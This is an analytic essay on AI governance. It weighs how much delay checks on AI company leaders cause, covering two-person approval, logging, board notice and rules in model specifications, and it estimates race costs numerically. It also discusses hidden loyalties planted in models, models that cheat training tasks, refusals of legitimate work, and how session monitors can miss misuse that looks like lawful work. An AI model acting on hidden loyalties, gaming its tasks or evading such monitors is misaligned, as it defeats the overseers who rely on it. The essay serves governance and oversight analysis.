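Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that the safety rules then under discussion would cost around 1% or 2% of what it costs to train a model. Taking 2% off Parrack's ratio of nine to one would leave about 8.8 to one. The estimate is a good answer to the claim that such rules would be expensive enough to hand China the lead, but it does not cover time spent waiting for an approval, which can hold up a project for a week even if the approval itself costs almost nothing.

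### Whether the race has a finish line

A delay of a few days matters most if whoever finishes second gets nothing. Some people doubt that the AI race works this way. They think the runner-up gets a similar system a few months later, and the larger rewards go to whoever uses AI most widely and effectively. Parrack's figures give this view some support, since they imply that the United States could run about nine times as much AI in its economy and armed forces as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

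In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to match human ability soon but to transform the physical world slowly. If they are right, a company that loses a week gets the benefits a week late but loses little else.

The opposing view is that AI will soon speed up its own development, so each week of delay will matter more as research gets faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, a rival one week behind would be missing ten weeks of progress at the old pace, and might not be able to defend itself against whatever the leader had built.

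There is good evidence that progress has sped up. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses OpenAI's graph of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. The evaluator METR analysed OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Jurkovic draws on a separate METR report about AI research at Anthropic and argues that, without a slowdown, superintelligence could come in less than two years.

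METR's calculation supports the claim that a week now brings more progress than it used to, but it does not show that a week's lead lasts, because it covers only one company's models and rivals may have sped up as well. A leader who relies on self-improving AI to defend the first premise still has to explain why the runner-up could not copy or steal the breakthrough.

### Why close races are more dangerous

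*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to study how the size of a lead affects safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone.

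The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team can afford this much safety:

safety level = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2, because if it chose any more, the second team would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the lead grows to 0.6, the chance falls to 40%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is 60%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise with more teams, and that it rises when teams know more about one another's progress.

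A chief executive who argues that the race is close and the rival is terrible is therefore describing the conditions under which the model predicts the most recklessness. That gives directors a reason to examine the leader's decisions more closely. But the disaster in the model is an accident, not misuse by a leader, and the model assumes that safety always slows development, while some checks cause no delay.

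### Putting a number on one lost day

A director can combine these questions by estimating s, the amount by which one day of delay lowers the company's chance of being ahead when it matters.

Suppose a company is roughly level with its main rival, and at the decisive moment is equally likely to be anywhere from 180 days behind to 180 days ahead. It is ahead in half of this 360-day range, so its chance of winning is 50%. Losing one day shifts the range to between 181 days behind and 179 days ahead. The chance of winning falls by 1/360, so s is about 0.28 percentage points.

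These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the range, and it should describe the lead at the decisive moment, which is less certain than the lead today. A narrower range makes each day more expensive:

| Possible lead | Cost of one day (s) | Cost of 3 days | Cost of 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days behind to 30 ahead | 1.67 points | 5 points | 50 points |
| 90 days behind to 90 ahead | 0.56 points | 1.7 points | 23 points |
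| 180 days behind to 180 ahead | 0.28 points | 0.8 points | 12 points |
| 365 days behind to 365 ahead | 0.14 points | 0.4 points | 6 points |

The last two columns use the two views of Anthropic's delay. If a company in the main example lost all six weeks from its lead, its chance of being ahead would fall from 50% to about 38%. If it really lost only three days, the chance would still be above 49%. Getting the number of lost days right matters more here than choosing between a range of 180 or 365 days.

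Treating every lead in the range as equally likely simplifies the arithmetic. If leads near zero are more likely than large ones, each day of delay has a larger effect. For example, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread as the 180-day range gives a loss of about 0.38 points per day.

The estimate can also differ greatly between the two races. If the United States would be between 90 and 270 days ahead of China at the decisive moment, any delay shorter than 90 days still leaves it certain to be ahead, so s is zero. The same three-day delay could reduce an American company's chance of being ahead of a domestic rival by almost two percentage points if its possible leads ran from 90 days behind to 90 days ahead.

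To turn s into a loss, the director also needs to estimate how much worse the rival would be. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a developer that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right if it builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a competitor does. The 80% must describe the company without the check. On these figures, losing the race would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. With s at 1/360, each lost day lowers that chance by about 0.06 points, or one in 1,800.

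## Measuring how much time a check costs

People who favour checks on leaders often reply to the race argument that a good check barely slows the company, since a second signature takes minutes and a log takes no time from the person using the model. This is true of some designs, but others cause much longer delays. A director can tell which kind a check is by estimating d, the number of days of progress the company loses to it in a year.

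### From a list of actions to a number of days

The estimate needs four facts about the company:

1. Which actions the check covers. People can count "opening a version of the model without safeguards" but not "sensitive uses of AI".
2. How often those actions happen in a year.
3. What share of them lie on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. A wait anywhere else delays nothing.
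4. How long each wait lasts, from the request to the moment work can continue. Time that the person would have spent waiting anyway, for example for a free machine, does not count.

delay (d) = actions per year × share on the critical path × average wait

Suppose a company requires a second person to approve each request for access to a model without safeguards, and there are 60 requests a year. One in five is on the critical path, and each of those twelve waits four hours, so d is 48 hours, or 2 days. If a committee took 14 days to decide each of the twelve instead, d would be 168 days.

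The table adds two other arrangements for comparison. Its last column uses the earlier example of two evenly matched companies, in which each lost day lowers the chance of being ahead by 1/360.

| Who approves the twelve urgent requests | Wait for each | Delay in a year (d) | Fall in the chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague on call | 15 minutes | 3 hours | 0.03 points |
| A colleague between other tasks | 4 hours | 2 days | 0.6 points |
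| A manager who answers the next day | 24 hours | 12 days | 3.3 points |
| A committee | 14 days | 168 days | 47 points |

The committee lowers the company's chance of being ahead from 50% to about 3%. A chief executive who objects that this rule is too slow is right, even though it protects against the same misuse as the rule that delays the company by two days.

The 168 days are a worst case in which the waits come one after another. If the requests reached the committee in four batches of three, the company would lose 56 days. It would lose even less if staff could foresee a request and submit it two weeks early.

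The number of actions a rule covers matters as much as the length of each wait. Forethought points out that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them a little further) during research, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its specification. A rule covering every fine-tuning run might apply to 6,000 actions a year instead of 60. If the same share were on the critical path and each wait still took four hours, the waits would total 200 days, although many would overlap.

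The share on the critical path is the hardest of the four facts to establish. One way is to ask what people did while they waited. If an engineer worked on something else and the project finished on the same day, the wait lost no time. A wait that holds up one project may still set the company back by less than its full length, as forecasters expect of Anthropic's postponed training run. But a short wait can also cause a longer delay. A team that gets its approval four hours late may miss its slot on a computing cluster and wait a week for another.

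Directors should also ask for the mean wait, because a "typical" wait can obscure long delays. Suppose eleven of the twelve requests take an hour each and the other arrives on the Friday evening before a long weekend and waits 85 hours. Multiplying the typical wait of one hour by twelve gives a loss of half a day a year, but the actual loss is four days, nearly all of it from one request that an approver on call could have answered sooner.

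### Costs besides waiting

Staff time is usually the smallest of the other burdens. If the requester and the approver together spend half an hour on each of the 60 requests, the rule takes 30 hours a year. That time matters only if the company's pace depends on the approver's own work.

A check can slow research more by using computing power than by making people wait. If Parrack's estimate of how computing power affects research speed also holds for small changes, a company that uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring does research about 0.5% more slowly, losing nearly two days a year. Reading a few executives' sessions should take far less than 1% of the company's computing power, unless those executives direct thousands of AI agents whose work also needs reading.

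Suppose logging the chief executive's sessions adds a 1% yearly chance of a leak that would give a rival 60 days of progress. The expected loss is 0.6 days. Other checks make leaks less likely. If a two-person rule lowered the yearly chance of a theft worth 90 days to a rival by three percentage points, it would save an expected 2.7 days, more than the two days of delay it causes in the main example. These probabilities are invented, but a leader who objects to a check because of leaks should be willing to offer estimates.

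Records also create legal exposure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during security tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, requested the prompts given to the models and asked what their written reasoning showed and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. A company's lawyers may prefer not to have such records. A director should count the work of answering requests like these as part of the burden of keeping records, but not the risk that a log will reveal real wrongdoing by a leader, since the log is kept to reveal it.

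Caution is the hardest effect of a check to see. People who expect a slow or hostile reviewer may drop a good idea or save up several changes and submit them together, and a record of waiting times shows neither. To learn about these effects, the director has to ask staff what they decided not to request.

### Where the cost of each kind of check falls

A rule in a model specification delays work only when the model refuses a legitimate request, because otherwise nobody has to wait for a person's approval. For example, safety researchers sometimes train deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, and a model that refuses to help plant a hidden loyalty might refuse to help them too. The total delay is the number of wrong refusals multiplied by the average time it takes to get an exemption.

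With multi-party authorization, nearly all of the delay is the wait for the second person. The company can shorten it by having more approvers, keeping one on call and letting people request approval in advance.

Logging with review holds up no work. It costs reviewers' time and some computing power, besides the risks of leaks and legal exposure.

Board notice and board approval delay a company by very different amounts. A leader can give notice and continue preparing, so a notice period delays the company only if it outlasts the preparations. Approval may have to wait until the board meets. If directors meet every three months and cannot vote in between, a request made at a random time waits about six weeks on average. A standing group of two or three directors who can vote by telephone might answer the same day.

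An outside audit can delay all use of a model if the company must wait for the auditors to finish. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a way to avoid this delay in the company's own audits of model behavior. Under these goals, which Anthropic retired in October 2026, the official responsible for its safety policy could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use of a new model before the audit was complete, as long as the company finished the audit and sought another approval within a reasonable period. This saves time but gives up some protection, because a model with a hidden loyalty may have helped build its successor before anyone finds out.

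Automation may shorten audits without that drawback. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated system with the outsiders the company pays to find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 cases, which covered eight questions and three generations of safeguards. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months. Looking for a hidden loyalty is a different task and may be harder to automate.

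Protected reporting by staff takes no time until somebody files a report. Investigators then have to spend time on it, even if it turns out to be mistaken. This delays a project only if the company stops work during the investigation.

### What surveys of software teams found

The best evidence on slow approvals comes from ordinary software companies. Many require approval from a change advisory board, a group outside the team, before new code goes live. DORA, a Google research programme, has surveyed software workers for years about such practices and their teams' performance.

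In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed the surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Teams that needed outside approval released software less often and took longer to release it and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

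DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* returned to the question with a survey of almost 1,000 people. It sorted teams into four groups by how often they released software, how long finished code took to go live, how quickly they restored service after a failure and how many changes failed. Code went live in less than a day in the best group and took between one and six months in the worst. Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside body or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst group. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval reduced failures.

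DORA also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to release less often and put more into each release, so a failure does more damage. The same could happen at an AI company if researchers save up requests for a committee and then ask for broad access to cover all of them.

These results don't prove that approval boards make teams slow. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that the same people describe both their approval process and their confidence in getting changes through it, so a frustrated employee may rate both poorly. DORA also observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some teams may have boards because they were already weak.

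The surveys also measured failures such as outages, not misuse. A board that cannot spot a software bug might still stop a chief executive from using a model to spy on directors. So the finding that outside approval does not reduce failures does not show that outside approval would fail to prevent misuse. The finding about delay applies more easily to checks on misuse, because it concerns only the time spent waiting for approval.

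DORA agreed that nobody should control a process from start to finish, a separation that standards such as the card-payment security rules often require. It suggested that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automatic tests to catch errors. It found no evidence that industry affected performance, except that retail teams did somewhat better, and concluded that even highly regulated firms could be fast. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best group.

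Based on the findings, DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that companies measure how long changes wait for approval, save close scrutiny for the risky ones, and make the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. A director could ask for all of this in a check on a chief executive.

The advice to use a colleague on the same team is harder to follow when the check is on a leader. An engineer can review another engineer's code without fearing for their job, but may not feel able to refuse the chief executive. The approver needs to be someone the leader cannot easily punish, and that person is likely to be further from the work and slower to understand the request. A company can reduce the delay by training a few approvers in advance and giving them protected positions.

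Two other sources add a little support. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that companies with less rigid and less manual approvals managed changes more effectively. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a conference talk about the restaurant chain Wendy's, identified the company's approval board as the main obstacle to releasing software. Wendy's reached that conclusion with Google Cloud, which sells services to companies that want to release software faster.

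The figures on approval boards are now seven years old, and AI has changed how people write software. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that 95% of respondents relied on AI. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) reported nearly 5,000 respondents and concluded that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. DORA issued a 2026 report on the financial return from AI coding tools, which Kodus' *DORA 2026* connects to code review. If AI writes code in minutes, a four-hour wait for a reviewer takes up more of the total time.

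### Two-person approval at Anthropic

Anthropic already uses multi-party authorization for its most sensitive files, the model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the company's safeguards. According to a security report Anthropic published in May 2025, an employee who needs access identifies themselves with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

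This was one of more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes it as following the practice of other security-conscious organisations, so the company did not regard it as an experiment.

Anthropic also tightened its review of changes to code that handles model weights and security. It required extra reviewers for some changes and made particular teams responsible for the most important files. To save time, it used its AI model Claude to help with routine reviews. Anthropic reported that these measures did not significantly slow its engineers. That is encouraging, but the company gave no figures, and its statement covers the code reviews, not the two-person rule for weights.

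According to the security report, about 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, at the low end of the 5% to 10% that the company's own standard called for. Most of their work has nothing to do with checking leaders, so a two-person rule takes up a small part of their time.

The rule's purpose also limits what a director can learn from it. Anthropic designed the controls mainly against outside thieves and employees without access to the weights. It left out "sophisticated insiders", people who already have access or can request it, and a chief executive could easily be one of them. So Anthropic's experience shows that a leading AI company can use a two-person rule and still compete, but not how the rule works when the person requesting access can fire the person who approves it.

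### When reviewers cannot keep up

Reviewers can become a bottleneck even if they start out fast. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this happened with the tasks the company uses to train its models. Automated monitors flagged tasks that were broken or that a model could pass by cheating, and a person had to decide each case. By spring 2026, staff were producing new tasks faster than the system could vet them.

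In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and put them back only after fixing them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so the company was spending time on review without getting its full benefit.

In a standard queueing model, delays grow sharply as a reviewer nears full capacity. Suppose one reviewer can handle ten requests a day on average, and requests arrive at random times and take random amounts of time to review. With five requests a day, the average request takes a fifth of a day from arrival to answer. With nine a day it takes a full day, and with 9.9 it takes ten days. A director who measures a four-hour wait this year should therefore ask how many requests the company expects next year, especially if AI agents will be making them.

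Larger safety efforts in the same year took much more of Anthropic's staff time than a second signature would. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents, it stopped using its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic chose these measures to make its models and systems safer, and they did not restrict its leaders in particular. People who cite them to show how much time checks on leaders take are including a different kind of work.

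Anthropic checked a sample of its training data against its specification for Claude, found no problems that other reviews had missed, and stopped doing the check routinely. Companies can reduce the total delay by dropping such checks, as long as the leader whom a check restrains isn't the one who decides to drop it.

### Karnofsky's small tax and Forethought's concessions

Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and earlier co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that well-designed measures can give a company very large safety benefits for a very small "tax", meaning a loss of speed or money. His examples of useful work include security measures that stop anyone from giving a model a hidden loyalty during training.

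Karnofsky knows Anthropic from the inside, but he also has a large financial stake in it, because his wife is its president and co-founder. He would gain if people believed that the company could be both safe and fast. Selection is also a problem, because Karnofsky wants Anthropic to develop measures that take little time, which other companies are more likely to copy. A company that looks for such measures will find some, but a director can learn little from them about how long a check proposed for another reason would take.

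Forethought wants strong checks on leaders but is less optimistic about their downsides. It thinks rules that reliably prevent AI-enabled coups are hard to write without significantly harming productivity and other goals. It also concedes that many of the security measures it recommends could reduce productivity or create legal risk. These measures include having several people review all the code used to develop a model and giving different teams control of different stages of development.

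Forethought adds that overcautious rules are harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. A leader who wants to abolish a two-person rule for bad reasons will find it much easier if the rule has delayed the company's work by weeks and the staff hate it. Supporters of a check therefore have their own reason to measure and reduce the delay it causes.

Some of Forethought's proposals would take very little time. A company can take a digital fingerprint of a model when training ends, store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, and later check that the model still matches it. Any change to the model changes the fingerprint, so people can detect tampering without anyone having to wait for approval.

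Karnofsky and Forethought could both be right, since Karnofsky describes what good design can achieve and Forethought considers a whole programme of protections. Small delays also add up. Ten rules that each take two days a year would together take 20, which in the main example would lower the chance of being ahead by more than five percentage points.

### What AI companies have not published

No frontier AI company appears to have published the figures needed to calculate d for a check on its leaders. Outsiders do not know how often executives or their staff ask for models without safeguards, how long approval takes, or how many of those requests hold up important work. Anthropic's account of its spring and summer pauses gives the length of several of them, but no estimate of how much they will delay its next model.

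By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype work environments with extreme security and run real tasks in them to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It has not released the result. In May it doubted that completely isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, but in October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

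Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. If those records include the time of each request and approval, the company could calculate how long each approval took. It already shares sensitive information without publishing it, by giving the full version of its safety plan to all full-time employees, the board and the trust, and an edited version to the public.

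A director at another company could measure the delay without waiting for Anthropic. The company could try a two-person rule for three months and record when each request arrives, when it is answered and what the requester does in between. At 60 requests a year, the trial would cover about 15, of which perhaps three would be on the critical path. Three cases are too few to estimate d precisely, but they would be enough to show whether people were waiting four hours or two weeks.

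## Sorting the decisions a check should touch from those it should leave alone

A rule that covers 60 actions a year delays a company much less than one that covers 6,000, so a board has to choose carefully which decisions a check applies to. One reply to the race argument is that checks on leaders apply mainly to misuse, and a company can win without misusing anything. A director can test that reply on any decision by asking whether a leader who was trying only to win the race would need to make it alone and without a record.

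The two conditions call for different checks. A leader who has to decide alone but doesn't need the decision to go unrecorded can accept a record, or a notice to the board. If the leader doesn't need to decide alone either, requiring a second signature only adds a delay. A check on misuse seriously obstructs an honest leader only when the leader needs both to decide alone and to keep the decision unrecorded. "Unrecorded" here means that nobody else could ever find out. A company can keep a decision secret from rivals, the press and most of its staff and still have a record of it.

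| Decision | Does winning require acting alone? | Does it require leaving no record? | Suitable check on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Sometimes, to use free computing power at once | No, many staff take part | None |
| Buying chips or data-centre space | Sometimes, to close a deal | No, there is a contract | None beyond normal spending limits |
| Hiring a researcher | Often | No | None |
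| Releasing a model | Sometimes, to answer a rival | No, the release is public | None |
| Moving computing power between teams | Often | No | A record, and board notice if a large share goes to a project that only the leader controls |
| Changing the model specification | No | No | Publication, and approval by someone besides the leader |
| Training a model against its specification | No | No | A second person reads the plan, and only the board can allow it |
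| Using a model without safeguards | No | No | A second signature and a log |
| Switching off logging | Rarely, to fix a fault | No | A second signature and an automatic record of the gap |
| Withholding a model's abilities from the board | No | No | Board notice |

The first four decisions are ordinary strategy, and a check on misuse can leave them alone. The last five are different because a leader who makes them alone and in secret gains the company almost nothing in the race. Competition with China is a reason to hide a new model's abilities from the public, but not from directors, who already keep company secrets. Keeping directors uninformed also makes it harder for them to oppose a leader who knows what the model can do.

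These answers are judgements, and a chief executive may dispute some of them. A fair way to settle a dispute is to ask for a past occasion when the company gained time because one person made that kind of decision without a record.

Directors should also judge a decision by its effect rather than its name. Hiring and firing are usually ordinary decisions, but dismissing the person who reads the chief executive's logs is an exception because it affects oversight of the chief executive.

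### Karnofsky's rule for training models

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky suggested a rule for one row of the table. Nobody would be able to train a model until they had explained what they were training it to do and why, and had shown someone else the plan and the data. The company's own rules would forbid training that contradicts the model's published specification, and even the chief executive would have no authority to do it unless, for example, the board publicly revoked the policy.

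Suppose a leader wants the next model to favour the leader's private interests, and the second person sees the training data and refuses. The leader could replace that person with someone more obliging, or ask the board for permission, which a board the leader controls might give. But the board would have to announce its decision, so staff, customers and officials would learn that the company's models might no longer behave as described. Once they were looking for a hidden loyalty, it would be much less useful to the leader.

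The rule leaves strategy alone because a specification describes how a model should behave, while strategy concerns what the company builds and sells. The chief executive could still choose the next model's size, abilities, price and starting date. A leader who thinks the published rules make the model worse than a rival's can change them openly and train the model to follow the new version. The rule also doesn't force a company to publish every detail. OpenAI (2025) says the public version of its specification may omit some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends.

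The rule as stated would forbid the deceptive models that safety researchers study, as well as "helpful-only" models. The company would need to exempt both, and the exemption should cover only listed models that stay in a restricted environment. Otherwise a leader could describe a disloyal model as an experiment and then use it for real work.

The rule also depends on who can change the specification, because a chief executive who can rewrite it alone could do so just before training and still comply. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic's specification does not state who must approve changes to it. He also thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on very difficult questions. Under Karnofsky's rule, a company could still revise its specification every month, provided that it publishes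 each revision and the leader is not the only person who approves it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a broader process, in which anyone at the company can propose a change and people from several departments approve the final text. That makes a secret change harder. How well the process constrains the chief executive depends on whether the approvers can say no and keep their jobs.

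Karnofsky called his ideas "very early thinking". He expects companies to differ widely, from those where any hacker could plant a hidden loyalty in a model to those where even the chief executive would find it very hard, and he sees much of the problem as information security. He had also heard of training two models in parallel and checking for differences. That would take far more computing power than asking a second person to read a plan, so it would be much harder to argue that it wouldn't slow the company down.

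### What the published specifications say about illegitimate power

Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes a passage from it that tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. Claude is therefore meant to provide some of the resistance that a leader would once have met from staff. Anthropic can revise the constitution, so anyone relying on this passage should check that the current text still contains it.

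OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the earlier text and found its "red lines" unchanged. In the 2025 wording, OpenAI will not allow people to use its models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes", or for persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI applies these limits to all deployments of its models, which on a natural reading includes use inside the company.

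Anthropic's wording is more direct because it names the company as a possible wrongdoer. OpenAI's red lines describe harms without specifying who might ask for them. But OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority, and the highest level, called root, comes only from the Spec and the detailed policies within it. An OpenAI employee therefore cannot override a root-level rule by typing an instruction to the model.

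Several additions in October would make it harder for a leader to get around the rules. Mowshowitz reports that under them, a model should flag evidence that human oversight has been compromised, and should not evade a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. It should also "treat the side effects of its actions as real" even when someone describes the task as a simulation or a test, unless it is explicitly instructed otherwise. A leader might try to use that exception.

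A specification can still fail as a check on a leader. OpenAI says its Spec is partly a target, which its models do not fully meet because training cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour. A leader with access to a helpful-only model faces few refusals anyway. Karnofsky notes that a leader who does meet a refusal can try other prompts or retrain the model.

The company might also use a different specification internally. A comment under *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, about the February 2025 version, describes a hypothetical public chatbot that follows the published rules while a stronger internal model, used for research, security and lobbying, follows unpublished rules that favour the company. A director can ask whether the published specification covers every internal model and, if not, who approved the exceptions.

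Outsiders may have little power to enforce Claude's constitution. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as, in practice, a tool for training the model and not a source of legal liability. An article in Lawfare similarly places the real power with the corporation that builds and configures the model. A promise that Claude will refuse Anthropic's leaders is therefore much stronger if those leaders can't secretly retrain Claude. Karnofsky's rule tries to ensure that they can't.

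### Misuse that looks like lawful work

The sorting question works best on actions that people can recognise. Switching off a log is easy to identify, but using a model to write to a legislator could be part of the company's normal lobbying or of a leader's private campaign for power, and the letter might be identical in either case. Cyber defence is similar, because testing a company's own network for weaknesses takes many of the skills needed to break into someone else's. The legitimate and illegitimate uses differ in who authorised the work and what it is for, and the leader's own account may be the only evidence the model has of either.

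Training AI to obey the law doesn't solve this. Karnofsky suggests that a good minimum is to train models to refuse illegal orders. But Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the AI to have ethical limits too, and managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The AI would then carry out unethical but legal orders, which could include giving later models a hidden loyalty.

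Misuse can also be gradual. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, describes in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* how a head of state may take over a democracy, with Venezuela as his main example, by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists and changing laws until the old checks no longer work. Observers may later agree that a coup took place without being able to say on which day. A company leader who uses AI to weaken opponents over many months could be just as hard to catch at any one step.

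Reviewing single sessions is a weak defence against this. Suppose executives run 2,000 sessions a year with the strongest model, and ten of those belong to an illegitimate scheme. A monitor that flags 80% of bad sessions and 1% of honest ones would flag eight of the bad sessions and about twenty honest ones, few enough for a reviewer to read easily. But if each bad session looks exactly like honest lobbying, the monitor flags it only 1% of the time, and the chance that it flags any of the ten is about 10%.

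Reviewers can do better by comparing whole projects with the work the company has approved. For example, the head of public policy could keep a list of the company's lobbying campaigns. Ten sessions on a campaign that isn't on the list would stand out, even if each session looked normal on its own. The comparison takes reviewers' time but doesn't delay the leader.

The twenty false alarms also affect what the AI should do. Karnofsky thinks it would be "extremely disastrous" to train models to report or sabotage their users, because the models would sometimes be wrong. He is also reluctant to have AI cooperate with every order, since that would remove the restraint that human helpers provide. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested a reporting system that catches mistakes before they harm the accused, and thought that even a low chance of being reported could deter a leader. A flag that only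 prompts a colleague to read a log fits that description. Reviewing twenty mistaken flags at half an hour each would take ten hours a year.

So the reply holds for this kind of misuse only if the company relies on logs. A board that tried to prevent it through advance approval would have to review all lobbying and cyber defence, most of which is ordinary work.

### How a narrow check spreads

A check can also grow to cover ordinary work after the company adopts it. Suppose a rule requires a second signature to use a model without safeguards. After an embarrassing leak, the board extends the rule to "sensitive research", and cautious staff start asking for approval of routine experiments. Reviewers have little reason to turn these requests away, because they will be blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for causing a delay. Within a year the rule could be slowing the work it was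 meant to leave alone.

A chief executive who raises this danger has a reasonable objection, and the board can address it in the rule's wording. The rule can list specific actions, and any addition to the list can expire after six months unless the board renews it. Directors can also ask every year how many requests the rule covered. If the number has risen from 60 to 600, they should find out why before renewing any additions.

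Companies can also weaken their rules. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although an AI model he consulted predicted that it would make little difference in practice. Companies sometimes need to relax a rule, but the leader it restrains should not make that decision alone.

Some proposals to prevent misuse would constrain ordinary strategic decisions from the start. Forethought wants AI companies to share their models' capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. A leader who only wants to win the race might have honest reasons to refuse, since each new user could leak secrets or help a competitor. Sharing may still be worth the risk, but its supporters can't claim that it affects only wrongdoers.

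### Honest but reckless decisions

Suppose a chief executive starts a training run before the security team has fixed a serious weakness, because a rival is about to release a better model. The staff know about the weakness, the decision is on record, and the chief executive wants only what is good for the company. This isn't misuse, but if thieves then steal the model, the damage could be worse than most misuse would cause.

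Recklessness, unlike misuse, means taking an unreasonable risk with a decision that is the leader's to make. Karnofsky suspects that some people in AI would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. A reckless leader may be open about such a gamble, and a log would record it without preventing it.

A board that wants to stop reckless decisions needs some power over strategy, such as the power to delay a training run or a release. The committee that can halt OpenAI's releases has such a power. The race argument is much stronger against this kind of power, because an honest leader may need to act quickly and the board may be wrong about the risk. Directors should defend it separately from checks on misuse and estimate how much delay it would cause. If they present it as a check on misuse, they give the leader a reason to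 reject the narrower checks too.

The two problems can arise in the same decision. If the chief executive tells directors that the weakness has been fixed when it hasn't, he or she takes away a choice the board was entitled to make. Requiring notice to the board would help with both problems, since directors can't object to a risk they don't know about.

### A suspected spy

Leaders sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. They may be negotiating a merger, handling a complaint against a manager or fixing a security flaw that nobody outside knows about. It is hardest to decide whether a check should apply when the company's own staff might be the danger.

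Suppose the head of security tells the chief executive that an engineer may be passing research to a foreign government. The chief executive wants to search the engineer's messages and file transfers with the strongest internal model. The ordinary version refuses to go through private messages, so the chief executive asks for a version without safeguards. The chief executive also wants to start immediately, with logging turned off because the engineer has friends on the team that maintains the logs.

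All of this could be honest, but a leader who wanted to find out which employee had spoken to a journalist or complained to the board would ask for the same thing. A second person can't know the leader's motive, so the company needs a procedure that works whether or not the spy is real.

| What the leader needs | How the company can provide it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent further theft | Security staff restrict the engineer's access to model files | None |
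| A model that will search the messages | An approver on call, from outside the engineer's team, agrees to a search of one person's work accounts for three days | 15 minutes |
| An approver who is not a suspect | A named substitute takes over | Up to 15 minutes more |
| Secrecy from the engineer and the logging team | The system writes a sealed log, which two reviewers can open only together | None |
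| Freedom to continue without a board meeting | The leader notifies one independent director within a day | None |

The leader can therefore start within half an hour. Even if the whole company stopped work for that time, its chance of being ahead would fall by only about 0.006 percentage points in the example of two evenly matched companies. In practice no research would wait for the search, so it would not slow the company's progress.

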